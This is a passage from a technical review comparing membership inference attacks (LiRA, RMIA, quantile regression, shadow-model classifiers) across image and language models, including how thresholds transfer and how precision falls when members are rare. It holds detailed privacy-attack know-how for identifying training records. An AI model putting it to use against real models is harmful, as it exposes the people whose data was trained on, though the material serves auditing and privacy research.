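Quantile regression was hardly better than a single threshold on CIFAR-10, where the attacker had only 25,000 non-members to learn from. It did far better than LiRA on ImageNet, which has about twenty times as many images. On every dataset, the attack whose thresholds had the lowest pinball loss on non-members was also the best attack. Shadow models and quantile regression thus both estimate how high the target's score for a non-member could reasonably be.

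The ImageNet result may not carry over to other models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran quantile regression against their own ImageNet models and identified only 0.06% of members at an FPR of 0.01%. They used a stricter FPR and a different target, but the gap is large enough that one success on ImageNet is a weak reason to choose this attack.

### With 256 shadow models

Jebreel, Khalil and two co-authors tested LiRA with 256 shadow models in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* and varied how well the target was protected against overfitting. The first CIFAR-10 model used fairly standard training. The second added stronger image alterations, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and a larger penalty on parameter size. The third used similar measures and started from a network pretrained on ImageNet (transfer learning).

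| | Standard training | Against overfitting | Also with transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's test accuracy | 93.6% | 94.1% | 97.0% |
| Members found at 0.1% FPR, online LiRA | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Members found at 0.1% FPR, offline LiRA | 3.3% | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| Members found at 0.1% FPR, one global threshold | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| AUC, online LiRA | 0.765 | 0.658 | 0.566 |
| AUC, offline LiRA | 0.556 | 0.493 | 0.499 |
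| AUC, one global threshold | 0.600 | 0.562 | 0.531 |

On the first model, the global threshold found 0.10% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, which is no better than chance. Online LiRA found about a hundred times as many. These figures depend on thresholds set using the target's own labelled records, so an outside attacker's precision may be lower.

The global threshold nevertheless had a higher AUC than offline LiRA, 0.600 against 0.556. One likely reason is that offline LiRA doesn't use the outputs expected from models trained on the record. Suppose a hard record has an average logit of −2 in models trained without it and 5 in models trained with it, and its logit in the target model is −1. Only 16% of models trained without the record would be this confident, so offline LiRA scores it as a fairly likely member. But the target assigns the true class a probability of only 27%, far below what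 training on the record would normally produce. A global threshold correctly ranks such records near the bottom. This raises the AUC but doesn't help find members at a low FPR, where only the top-ranked records matter.

Protection against overfitting removed most of LiRA's success without making the target less accurate. The first model's accuracy gap was only about 6 points, but its average loss was 71 times as high on new data as on the training data. That ratio fell to 1.9 on the second model and 1.4 on the third. Across 41 model configurations, online LiRA generally found more members when the ratio was higher.

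Part of the fall may come from how LiRA estimates the spread of the logits. Using one shared estimate for all records instead of one per record raised the rate from 2.7% to 3.5% on the second model and from 0.5% to 0.8% on the third. Carlini and colleagues recommended a shared estimate only for attackers with fewer than 64 shadow models. An auditor of a well-trained target should probably try both methods, even with many more shadow models.

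As in Wang and colleagues' tests, repeating the attack with different random seeds changed which records it identified as members. In 12 runs on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA identified 4,833 photos as members in at least one run, but only 367 in all 12. The ranking of all photos by exposure was much more stable, with an average correlation of about 0.83 between runs. An auditor looking for people to protect would therefore do better to select many records from the top of the ranking than only the few above a strict threshold.

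### Why another 2026 study found the opposite

Chen and colleagues' results seem to contradict the case for calibration. Against their CIFAR-100 model, class-specific thresholds on modified entropy identified 8.9% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, while LiRA identified 2.5%. On the same dataset, Carlini and colleagues had found 1.4% for the thresholds and 27.6% for LiRA. An explanation needs to cover both why LiRA did so badly in Chen and colleagues' test and why the simpler thresholds did so well.

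LiRA's poor result is probably due largely to the small number of shadow models. Chen and colleagues trained five, on data separate from the target's. None had trained on the tested records, so they could be used to estimate only the "without" distribution, as in the offline attack. Using separate data shouldn't matter in itself, because Carlini and colleagues found that it didn't change offline LiRA's success. But five values are very few for estimating how often a non-member would reach an extreme score.

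The number of models can't be the whole explanation. In Bertran and colleagues' tests, LiRA found 9.7% of CIFAR-100 members with eight shadow models and, by the same calculation, about 7% with two. Using the offline version also seems to matter. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, offline LiRA found 6.0% of CIFAR-100 members even with 128 models trained without each record, while online LiRA found 15.8%.

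Neither point explains the 8.9% for class-specific thresholds. The global threshold in the same study reached only 0.10% on CIFAR-100, but it used one cut-off for all classes. The closer comparison is the 1.4% that Carlini and colleagues measured for Song and Mittal's attack, which used shadow models to get information about each class.

Choosing thresholds with the true membership labels could account for a large part of this difference. Chen and colleagues' low-FPR results come from a setting where the auditor knows which records are members and uses this to tune the attack. With a hundred thresholds, this tuning can overfit the tested records, which is hardly possible with a single threshold.

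Suppose the scores contain no information about membership, and each class has 50 members and 50 non-members. In each class, the auditor sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring non-member. Each member has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring higher than all 50 non-members, so the auditor would identify about 2% of members by chance, with no false positives. With 250 members and 250 non-members per class, the figure would be 0.4%. The attack therefore looks better when there are more classes with fewer records in each.

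The results for different datasets fit this pattern. All figures except the number of classes and the train-test gap are the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Target's dataset | Classes | Train-test gap | Class-specific thresholds | LiRA | RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 37.6 points | 8.9% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| 100 classes of ImageNet | 100 | 4.5 points | 6.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
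| CIFAR-100, broader classes | 20 | 25.4 points | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.9 points | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

Class-specific thresholds found many members only when there were 100 classes. Thresholds from shadow models were also less accurate than label-tuned ones, by 7 points on the ImageNet classes but by less than 2 points on CIFAR-100. Tuning can't explain the whole result, because the same thresholds found only 1.1% of members on a network fine-tuned for CIFAR-100, which also has 100 classes. The target must leak some information for the attack to reach 9%.

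**A more overfitted target** is a weaker explanation. The average loss of Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model was about 310 times higher on new data than on its training data, compared with 10 times for the standard CIFAR-100 model in the other 2026 study. Greater overfitting would make members easier to find, but it should help LiRA too. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model had an even wider accuracy gap, at 40 points, yet class-specific thresholds found only 1.4% of its members. On the ImageNet classes, these thresholds found 6.4% of members, although the gap was only 4.5 points.

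RMIA also found slightly more CIFAR-100 members than the class-specific thresholds did, using the same five shadow models as LiRA. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence against LiRA with very few models than against calibration in general. However, RMIA found no members on CIFAR-10 at this FPR. Tied scores may be the cause. If more than 0.1% of non-members beat every population record, they all get the highest possible score, and no threshold can separate them.

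Chen and colleagues could test how much the labels matter by choosing the class-specific thresholds on half of the labelled records and measuring the attack on the other half. Until someone does this, the 1.4% from shadow models is a safer estimate than 8.9% for the share of members that class-specific thresholds can find at an FPR of 0.1%.

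## How well does each work when the attacker is wrong about the target?

An attacker may have to guess three things about the target: its architecture, how its developers trained it, and where its training data came from. Wu and colleagues concluded that wrong guesses do little harm to training-based attacks but much more to threshold-based ones. Other tests suggest that the rule the attacker uses to identify training data matters less than where the attacker learned it. A rule learned from other models depends on all three guesses, while a rule learned from the target's own outputs depends only on the guess about the data.

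| Attack | Depends on guessing the architecture? | Depends on guessing the training method? | Depends on having similar data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack classifier trained on a shadow model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One threshold set on a shadow model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One threshold set on the target's non-members | No | No | Yes |
| LiRA and RMIA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantile regression | No | No | Yes |

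### The wrong architecture or training method

Wu and colleagues trained shadow models with one type of graph network and used them to attack targets of another type. In most pairings, the attack classifier's F1 fell by less than 0.1, but even a drop that small can remove much of the attack's advantage over guessing. In the matched tests its F1 ranged from about 0.55 to 0.89, and guessing probably scores about 0.5 on their measure, so a fall from 0.65 to 0.55 would remove two-thirds of the advantage. Their threshold attack uses no shadow model, so the attacker doesn't have to choose an architecture for one.

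Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, tested larger mismatches. They used each of four simple types of model as the target, the shadow model and the attack classifier. The four types were decision trees, logistic regression, k-nearest neighbours (which classifies a record by its five most similar training records) and naive Bayes (which weighs each feature separately). The table shows the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack classifier was a logistic regression.

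| Target model | Decision-tree shadow | Nearest-neighbour shadow | Logistic-regression shadow | Naive Bayes shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 90.4% | 90.1% | 88.8% | 67.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 51.7% | 69.9% | 65.3% | 55.6% |
| Logistic regression | 50.0% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 50.5% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 50.3% |

Shadow models of two other types worked nearly as well as a decision-tree shadow for attacking a decision tree, but a decision-tree shadow was almost useless against any other type of target. The type of attack classifier also affected accuracy. With a logistic-regression shadow and a decision-tree target, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 60.5% when the attack classifier was also a decision tree.

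Truex and colleagues nevertheless call these attacks transferable between model types, provided that the targets have the same training data. Part of their evidence is that accuracy varied less when they fixed the target's type than when they fixed the type of shadow model or attack classifier. On CIFAR-10, the average standard deviation with a fixed target was 6.4 percentage points. But this average includes the naive Bayes targets, where every attack's accuracy was close to that of guessing and so could hardly vary. The standard deviation, calculated from their results, was about 12 points for decision-tree targets and 0.2 points for naive Bayes. The choice of shadow model therefore matters a good deal when the target leaks information about its training data. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) concludes more cautiously, from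 a similar test on shopping records, that an attacker doesn't always need to know the target's exact configuration.

Pooling several types of shadow model reduces the risk from guessing the target's model type wrong. When Salem and colleagues did this on shopping records, precision and recall stayed within 0.02 of the matched attack for neural-network and logistic-regression targets. Against a random forest, precision fell from 1.00 to 0.94 and recall from 1.00 to 0.93.

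LiRA also works better when the attacker is slightly wrong about the target than when the attacker is very wrong. Bertran and colleagues ran it with four shadow models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using plain convolutional networks and wide residual networks of several sizes. Precision generally fell little when the shadow models and the target were different models from the same family, but it could fall a lot when they came from different families. LiRA's developers originally tested it on a publicly available ResNet-34 image classifier. When they used a smaller or larger ResNet for the shadow models, the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1% fell only from 5% to 4%.

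The same developers also varied the training method. Guessing the wrong optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, made almost no difference, but guessing the wrong image alterations weakened the attack more than anything else they tried. These alterations affect how strongly the target overfits, and LiRA also uses the attacker's guess about them to decide which altered copies of a photo to query.

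Quantile regression avoids these guesses because the attacker trains the second model on the target's outputs. The second model doesn't have to resemble the target because it never imitates it. Bertran and colleagues used one type of network to predict thresholds for ResNets of four sizes.

### Data from another source

Wu and colleagues also used shadow data from other domains. For example, they attacked a model trained on protein graphs using a shadow model trained on images converted to graphs. They report that the attack classifier remained effective, but that the threshold attack had a "dramatic reduction" in effectiveness. They give no table of results for this reduction, so its size is unknown.

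Salem and colleagues had earlier trained their shadow model on a dataset unrelated to the target's. Their attack classifier uses only the three largest scores, sorted, so the two datasets can have different classes and even different kinds of input. The table compares some of their results with results from a shadow model trained on matching data. In the last two rows, Google's commercial service trained both the shadow model and the target.

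| Shadow data | Target's data | Precision and recall, unrelated shadow data | Precision and recall, matching shadow data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of faces | CIFAR-100 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| News articles | CIFAR-100 | 0.94, 0.93 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Shopping records, 10 classes | News articles | 0.93, 0.92 | 0.88, 0.86 |
| Location records | Shopping records, 100 classes | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.90, 0.89 |
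| Shopping records, 100 classes | Location records | 0.87, 0.82 | 0.89, 0.86 |

The CIFAR-100 results are less surprising given that the target classified all of its training photos correctly but only 22% of new ones. The correctness rule alone would therefore be right 89% of the time on a balanced test. When members and non-members are this far apart, a boundary learned on almost any dataset will separate most of them. The attack failed to transfer between some pairs of datasets, such as handwritten digits and ten-class shopping records.

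Calibrated attacks can lose most of their power under a much milder mismatch. The RMIA paper tested this by attacking CIFAR-10 models with four shadow models trained on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. The global threshold in the table uses no shadow models, so the mismatch can't affect it.

| Attack | AUC, matching data | AUC, CINIC-10 shadow data | Members found at 0.01% FPR, matching data | Members found at 0.01% FPR, CINIC-10 shadow data |
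|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global threshold | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Per-record thresholds of Ye and colleagues | 0.635 | 0.615 | 0.65% | 0.04% |
| Offline LiRA | 0.546 | 0.552 | 0.97% | 0.03% |
| Offline RMIA | 0.710 | 0.668 | 2.91% | 0.22% |

All three calibrated attacks found over 90% fewer members at the low FPR, even though their AUCs barely changed or fell by a few points. When LiRA's developers attacked a CIFAR-10 model with shadow models trained on ImageNet photos, the attack also found fewer members at low FPRs, yet its AUC rose, which they could not explain. Reporting only the AUC can therefore hide most of the drop in members found at low FPRs.

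These attacks are sensitive to the shadow models' training data because they use those models to estimate how hard each record is to classify. A typical CIFAR-10 photo may differ from the photos a shadow model was trained on, so the shadow model gives it low confidence. The target's ordinary confidence in the photo is high by comparison, and the attack wrongly labels a non-member as a member.

This kind of mismatch can also weaken attack classifiers. Wang and colleagues trained shadow models on the CIFAR-10 part of CINIC-10 and attacked a target trained on the ImageNet part. Every attack in their ensemble, including the loss-trajectory classifier and the calibrated attacks, did significantly worse than with matching data. The ensemble still did better than any single attack in it.

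### Is a pattern of scores easier to transfer than a cut-off?

Salem and colleagues attribute their success to the similarity of the score vectors. They plotted the three largest scores of members and non-members with t-SNE, which draws similar vectors close together on a flat map. For the CIFAR-100 and news models, a single boundary separated the members of both models from the non-members. For handwritten digits and shopping records, where the attack had failed, members and non-members formed no clear clusters. The attack may have failed there because there was little to detect, rather than because the two models had different patterns.

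This may explain Wu and colleagues' finding. A classifier might learn a pattern that many models share, while a threshold is an absolute value that becomes wrong when a model's confidence is higher or lower overall. Salem and colleagues could not find one fixed threshold for all datasets, which fits this explanation.

An attack classifier that takes sorted scores can fail for the same reason as a threshold, because both depend on the scores' absolute values. Suppose a shadow model typically gives members a largest score of 0.99 and non-members 0.80, and the attacker sets the threshold at 0.95. If the target typically gives members 0.85 and non-members 0.60, the threshold misses nearly all the members. A classifier that receives the scores (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) will probably miss them too, because this vector looks much more like the shadow model's non-members than its members.

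The decision-tree shadow models of Truex and colleagues may have failed in this way. A fully grown decision tree usually gives its training records a probability of 1, while nearest neighbours and logistic regression give theirs lower probabilities. An attack classifier trained on the tree's outputs would label almost every record a non-member, which would explain an accuracy of 50.0% on the logistic-regression target. The target's outputs did contain usable information, since the classifier trained on a nearest-neighbour shadow model was right 64.3% of the time.

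With two classes, the second score adds no information, so a classifier that receives sorted scores can only apply one or more cut-offs to the largest score. Three of Wu and colleagues' seven datasets have two classes. If a sorted-score classifier transferred well between two of these datasets and a threshold on the largest score did not, the difference would have to come from where each attack put its cut-offs.

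Wu and colleagues also seem to have computed F1 scores differently for the two attacks, which may exaggerate the gap between them. On a balanced test, a threshold too strict to find any members would score zero, while a classifier that also found none would score 0.33.

### Attack classifiers trained once and reused

A classifier is more likely to transfer if its inputs are relative. Ilić and colleagues trained their attack classifier on ten transformers, the usual type of language model, each fine-tuned on three collections of text. They then applied it, without retraining, to other models and texts. Three of the new models, Mamba, RWKV and RecurrentGemma, process text substantially differently from a standard transformer. The table compares the classifier's AUC with those of three scores that need no training. EZ-MIA, from the same research group, measures how fine-tuning changed the probabilities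 at the tokens that the target predicts incorrectly.

| Attack | New transformers | Mamba | RWKV | RecurrentGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.622 | 0.867 | 0.786 | 0.860 |
| Change in loss from fine-tuning | 0.760 | 0.892 | 0.915 | 0.800 |
| EZ-MIA | 0.887 | 0.931 | 0.971 | 0.915 |
| Reused classifier | 0.908 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 0.936 |

Every attack, including the classifier, did better on the unfamiliar architectures than on new transformers, so those targets probably leaked more. The classifier's lead over the best hand-designed score was small on average. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 17.1% of members on the new transformers, compared with 6.1% for EZ-MIA, but on RecurrentGemma it found only 16.6%, compared with 22.6% for EZ-MIA.

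The classifier relies mainly on comparisons between the target and the same model before fine-tuning. Its inputs include the difference between the two models' losses and the rank each model gives to the other's most likely tokens. Ilić and colleagues also subtract the largest value from each group of raw scores, so a model's overall scale matters less. When they shuffled the comparison inputs between texts, the AUC on transformers fell by 0.39, compared with 0.26 when they shuffled the inputs that describe only the target.

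This design requires the attacker to have the original model from which the developers made the target, so the attacker must still know the target's architecture. The attacker can use one classifier on many architectures without retraining it, but the attack doesn't work on a model of unknown origin.

The variety of the training examples also mattered. The classifier trained on a single combination of model and dataset had an AUC of 0.998 on new texts from that combination, but 0.796 on other combinations. A classifier trained on the outputs of one shadow model, as in Wu and colleagues' attack, learns from examples that are no more varied.

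These results show that the scores still rank members above non-members on new models, but not that a cut-off chosen in advance would still work. AUC uses no particular cut-off, and for the TPR at a fixed FPR, the researchers choose the cut-off separately for each target. By these measures the plain loss transfers too, as Ilić and colleagues point out.

### Resetting the threshold on the target

If only the threshold is wrong, the attacker can correct it by querying the target with known non-members, as Ye and colleagues do with population data. In the invented example, the threshold of 0.95 was too strict for the less confident target. If ten of 1,000 non-members score above 0.80 on that target, lowering the threshold to 0.80 gives a false positive rate of about 1% and finds most of the members, whose typical score is 0.85.

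Wu and colleagues themselves write that an attacker can find suitable thresholds by querying the target with records from the same or a similar domain. The poor transferability they report therefore applies mainly when the attacker reuses a threshold set elsewhere. An attack classifier's usual cut-off of 0.5 may be just as wrong on a new target, but the attacker can likewise correct it by choosing a new cut-off from the classifier's outputs on known non-members.

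The remedy requires non-members from the right source, which an attacker who knows nothing about the target's domain won't have. Salem and colleagues' random inputs can replace them on only some datasets. When neither is an option, a classifier trained on unrelated data may work better, particularly against a heavily overfitted target. Wu and colleagues' conclusion is most likely to hold in this situation.

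A new cut-off can't help if the mismatch stops an attack's scores from ranking members above non-members. In the comparison with CINIC-10 shadow data, each attack's cut-off was set to produce an FPR of 0.01%, and the calibrated attacks still lost most of the members they would otherwise have found. The attacker would need better shadow models, such as ones that copy the target's outputs, as in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, or a method that doesn't use shadow models.

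Quantile regression is such a method, and *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* tests it where LiRA performs poorly, on classes absent from the shadow models' training data. The motivating case is an auditor who wants to check whether a model was trained on images of child sexual abuse but may not legally hold such images. The researchers divided CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes and removed one at a time from the attacker's data. At an FPR of 1% on the missing class, LiRA with 16 shadow models found an average of 1.4% of members, hardly better than guessing. Quantile regression found 3.8%, and on one class it found 11 times as many as the shadow-model attacks. RMIA often did worse than LiRA, even though the researchers let it use records from the missing class for its comparisons.

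The advantage was small on CINIC-10, up to twofold over RMIA on hospital records, and up to sixfold on newsgroup posts. On ImageNet, quantile regression found 9.0% of members when the attacker had data from all 1,000 classes. For classes missing from the attacker's data, it found about 3.8%, whether 100 or 900 classes were missing. The second model can estimate a threshold for an unfamiliar class because it learns which photo features go with high confidence, and many of these features also occur in other classes.

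The paper also proves when the attack will keep its intended FPR on new data. Let φ(x) be the list of features that the second model computes for a record x, and let the predicted threshold be a weighted sum of these features. For a non-member x, let e(x) be 1 − α if its score exceeds its threshold and −α if it doesn't, where α is the intended FPR. The attack has the intended FPR when e(x) averages zero. If the weights minimise the pinball loss, each feature multiplied by e(x) averages zero on the attacker's data.

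Now suppose that the new population contains the same kinds of records in different proportions, and that the ratio between its density and the old one is also a weighted sum of the features, v·φ(x). Then

average of e(x) on the new data = average of (v·φ(x))·e(x) on the old data = 0

and the FPR is unchanged. The proof doesn't cover how many members the attack will find. Its condition also fails if the missing class has features unlike anything in the attacker's data. In a rough check on three image datasets, the researchers found that a weighted sum fitted the ratio worst on CINIC-10, where quantile regression had the smallest advantage, and best on ImageNet.

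## Does a threshold set on shadow models hold on the target?

An attacker who correctly guesses the target's architecture, training method and data still has to choose a cut-off without knowing which records are members. Many papers instead report results at the cut-off that works best on the target's own members and non-members, as Carlini and colleagues did for LiRA. Finding that cut-off requires membership labels, which an auditor has but an outside attacker does not.

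An outside attacker usually sets the threshold on shadow models. When the intended FPR is around 1%, the target's FPR mostly stays close to that. At much lower rates, the threshold transfers less reliably, especially to targets that overfit little.

### The same attacks with and without labels

Chen and colleagues ran each attack in two modes. An auditor tuned the attack's settings, mainly thresholds, with the target's true membership labels, while an attacker tuned them on five shadow models. The table gives the accuracy on a balanced test, with the auditor's figure first.

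| Target model | Train-test gap | Modified entropy | LiRA | RMIA | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | 37.6 points | 82.0%, 80.3% | 74.2%, 67.5% | 75.3%, 74.3% | 80.5%, 80.5% |
| Small four-layer network on CIFAR-100 | 16.2 points | 65.2%, 60.3% | 63.7%, 55.6% | 63.4%, 63.3% | 62.3%, 62.1% |
| Pretrained transformer on CIFAR-100 | 13.6 points | 67.9%, 65.0% | 64.1%, 58.3% | 62.4%, 57.2% | 65.2%, 65.2% |
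| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 10.9 points | 66.2%, 60.6% | 56.2%, 52.8% | 56.5%, 53.6% | 61.2%, 61.0% |
| Wide network on 100 classes of ImageNet | 4.5 points | 63.0%, 56.1% | 60.3%, 59.7% | 60.6%, 60.3% | 57.3%, 51.1% |

Without the labels, modified entropy lost about 5% of its advantage over guessing on the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and 53% on the ImageNet classes. The drop tended to be larger where the train-test gap was smaller, except on the transformer. Even a misplaced threshold separates most members from non-members when the target is heavily overfitted, but its placement matters more when their scores overlap.

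Some of modified entropy's gap probably arises because the auditor's class-specific thresholds overfit the tested records. LiRA has only one threshold, so its loss of 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 suggests that the attacker's threshold was misplaced.

The way Chen and colleagues trained the shadow models may have contributed to LiRA's loss. They trained each one on a random 80% of the same auxiliary records. When one shadow model stands in for the target, the others have therefore trained on most of its members. This makes those members look less unusual than the real target's members, which no shadow model has trained on. But RMIA used the same shadow models and lost only 1.0 point, so this can't be the whole explanation.

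Which attack looks best also depends on whether labels are available. With labels, modified entropy was the most accurate of the four on every target in the table. Without them, quantile regression led narrowly on three targets and RMIA led on the other two. Quantile regression takes its thresholds from the target itself, and it lost almost no accuracy without labels on four of the five targets. On the ImageNet classes, however, it was barely better than guessing and RMIA was 9 points more accurate, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that quantile regression consistently outperforms the other methods when the attacker has no labels.

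Differences of a few points in these results are uncertain. Against the model trained with DP-SGD, LiRA was right 54.2% of the time without labels and 50.0% with them. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because an auditor who uses labels to pick the best cut-off for a given set of scores can't do worse than an attacker who guesses it.

### Aiming for one false alarm in 100,000

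*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* measures how far the target's FPR departs from the intended FPR. The researchers trained 256 models, each on about half of the available records, and used each in turn as the target. For each of the other 255, they found the threshold that gave the intended FPR on that model's own data, then applied the median of these thresholds to the target. The shadow models had the same architecture, training method and data source as the target, which is close to the best case for an attacker.

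The table shows the results of online LiRA for an intended FPR of 0.001%. All figures are averages over the targets, and the last two columns give the precision when 10% and 1% of the tested records are members.

| Target | Members found | Actual FPR | Precision, one in ten | Precision, one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against overfitting | 0.22% | 0.033% | 91% | 67% |
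| CIFAR-10, also with transfer learning | 0.08% | 0.017% | 71% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100, trained against overfitting | 0.30% | 0.002% | 94% | 70% |
| Shopping records, trained against overfitting | 0.02% | 0.001% | 81% | 58% |
| Traffic signs, with transfer learning | 0.04% | 0.037% | 33% | 26% |

When the researchers set the thresholds with each target's own labels, precision was 100% in every row because the test has too few non-members to measure an FPR as low as 0.001%. Each CIFAR-10 target has about 25,000 non-members, so a single false positive gives an FPR of 0.004%. To keep the FPR below 0.001%, the threshold must be above every non-member's score, so every record flagged in the test is a member.

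On the CIFAR-10 models trained against overfitting, the actual FPR averaged 33 times the intended one, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points across the 256 targets. Such a large spread around such a small average suggests a rare, severe failure. The figures would fit a case in which LiRA flagged about 7.5% of the non-members on one target and about 0.004% on the rest. The spread in the share of members found fits the same case, with nearly 8% of members flagged on that one target, where the attack would have been hardly better than guessing. For offline LiRA, the same arithmetic suggests that the attack flagged about two-thirds of all records on one target.

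An attacker might notice such a failure, because the attack would flag far more records than expected. The errors on the models with transfer learning would be harder to spot. They averaged 0.017%, with a much smaller standard deviation of 0.045 points, so the excess false alarms can't all come from one target.

The failed target has little effect on the 91% and 67% in the table, because the researchers computed the precision for each target and then averaged. Putting the average rates into the precision formula instead gives about 43% and 6%. These lower figures describe the flagged records from many targets pooled together, a large share of which would come from the failed target. The 91% and 67% are closer to what an attacker can expect on a typical target.

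Using the median contributes to this difference because it limits the influence of unusual shadow models. The resulting threshold suits a typical target but may not suit an unusual one. Ye and colleagues instead pool the non-members of all the shadow models and choose the threshold that the intended share of them would pass. With 255 shadow models and 25,000 non-members each, an FPR of 0.001% allows about 64 false positives. A single unusual shadow model could produce all of them, which would force a stricter threshold. The average FPR over many targets should then be closer to the intended one, but the attack would find fewer members on ordinary targets.

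### Why the extreme tail is hard to estimate

At an FPR of 0.1%, about 25 of a CIFAR-10 model's 25,000 non-members score above the threshold. At 0.001%, the expected number is 0.25, so the threshold depends on the single most extreme non-member. In one run of the LiRA study, the 256 models' own thresholds typically differed from their median by 27% at an FPR of 0.001% and by 7.5% at 0.1%. Pooling 12 runs raised these figures to 40% and 12%. Training more shadow models makes the median more reliable, but the right threshold for the target can still be far from it.

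Less extreme thresholds transfer better. For an intended FPR of 0.1%, the actual rate was 0.101% on the CIFAR-10 models with standard training, with a standard deviation of 0.022 points. For an intended FPR of 1%, Lassila and colleagues averaged the thresholds from ten simulated targets, and the actual rate on the real targets was close to 1%. For the same intended rate, the Merlin attack's FPR, calculated from the results of Jayaraman and colleagues, was between 0.7% and 0.9% on all four of their datasets.

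Thresholds set on shadow models hold less well on targets that overfit less, because fewer of these targets' members score far above the non-members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* adds that models trained in the same way can differ in overall confidence, and that these differences affect the most extreme likelihood ratios more once the scores of members and non-members overlap. On CIFAR-10 models trained to reduce overfitting, thresholds intended to give an FPR of 0.1% gave 0.189% on average.

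LiRA's estimates of the spread of each record's logits can add to the error. For example, an easy record might have an average logit of 5 in models trained with it and 4.5 in models trained without it, with a true standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target is unusually confident and gives the record a logit of 8, the likelihood ratio is about 5. But if the attacker has estimated the standard deviations as 1.1 and 0.9, respectively, the ratio comes out at about 38. An unusually confident target could produce many such inflated ratios, for both members and non-members.

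Using one shared estimate of the spread for all records averages out these chance errors. On the CIFAR-10 models trained to limit overfitting, this lowered the actual FPR from 0.033% to 0.002% and raised the share of members found from 0.22% to 0.64%. Precision rose to 97% when 10% of the records were members and to 80% when 1% were. An attacker can make this change without training more models.

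These tests also assume well-matched shadow models. Lassila and colleagues attacked a graph network using shadow models of another type, trained with a different optimiser. LiRA's AUC fell by 20 points, and a better threshold would not have prevented the drop because AUC is measured across all thresholds. LiRA also did worse than attack classifiers at low FPRs.

### When members are rare

Threshold errors explain only part of the low precision in the table, because precision also falls when a smaller share of the records are members. If the threshold had given exactly the intended FPR of 0.001% on the CIFAR-10 models trained to reduce overfitting, and the attack had found 0.22% of members, precision would be about 96% if a tenth of the records were members, but only 69% if a hundredth were.

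Few targets had a precision close to the 67% average. When the attack made no false alarms on a target, its precision was 100%. A single false alarm would lower that to about a third at a prior of one in a hundred. The standard deviation of 35 points reflects this mixture. A test with 25,000 non-members is too small to show what precision the attack would reach on a particular target over many more records.

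A more lenient threshold is easier to set but flags more non-members. At an intended FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's precision on the CIFAR-10 models with standard training was 51% when one record in a hundred was a member. Precision was also 51% when thresholds were set using the target's own membership labels, so the low precision came from the rarity of members, not from setting the threshold on shadow models. On the models trained to reduce overfitting, precision was 22%.

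Jayaraman and colleagues tested three attacks on data with ten non-members for every member, using thresholds that maximized precision on separate data. The table compares the resulting precision with the precision on a balanced test.

| Attack | Shopping records, balanced | Shopping records, ten to one | News articles, balanced | News articles, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 73% | 21% | 58% | 12% |
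| Merlin | 93% | 70% | 99% | 74% |
| Morgan | 98% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

Morgan, which combines Merlin with two thresholds on the loss, remained precise by flagging very few records. In the ten-to-one tests, it identified about 8 of 10,000 members on each dataset. So an attacker can sometimes be nearly certain about a few people even when members are rare. But with so few flagged records, one extra false alarm would lower the precision by about ten percentage points.

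### How far repeated runs agree

Even with a suitable threshold, the records an attack flags vary with the random seed. In the LiRA study, 12 runs on CIFAR-10 differed only in their seed. The researchers counted a photo as flagged in a run if LiRA identified it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At an FPR of 0.001%, the overlap between two runs averaged 50% on the measure that Wang and colleagues used, and the overlap across all 12 runs was 7.6%. The latter fell to 2.5% when the researchers added four runs with other training settings, a different architecture or transfer learning.

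Loosening the threshold to an FPR of 0.1% raised the overlap across the 12 runs to 15%, but LiRA then flagged 18,132 of the 50,000 photos in at least one run. At the stricter threshold, requiring a photo to be identified in at least two of the 128 models raised the overlap about as much, from 7.6% to 14%, while the number of photos flagged in all 12 runs fell only from 367 to 321.

Much of the disagreement between runs concerns photos near the 1% cut-off. Of the photos that were among the most exposed 1% in one run but not in another, 70% were still in the top 3% in the other run and 90% were in the top 6%. One of the same four photos ranked first in each of the 12 runs, though each of the four had widely varying scores.

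A fixed share of the ranking is more consistent than a strict threshold. Across the 12 runs, 368 photos ranked in the top 2.24% every time, almost the same number as passed the threshold every time. But only 2,280 photos ranked in the top 2.24% at least once, less than half as many as passed the threshold at least once.

The ranking combines results from all 256 models in a run, so it measures how exposed a photo is under a given training method. A photo with a low rank may still be easy to identify in the one model a company releases. Disagreement between runs is therefore not evidence that a particular model is safe.

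### Attack classifiers have a threshold too

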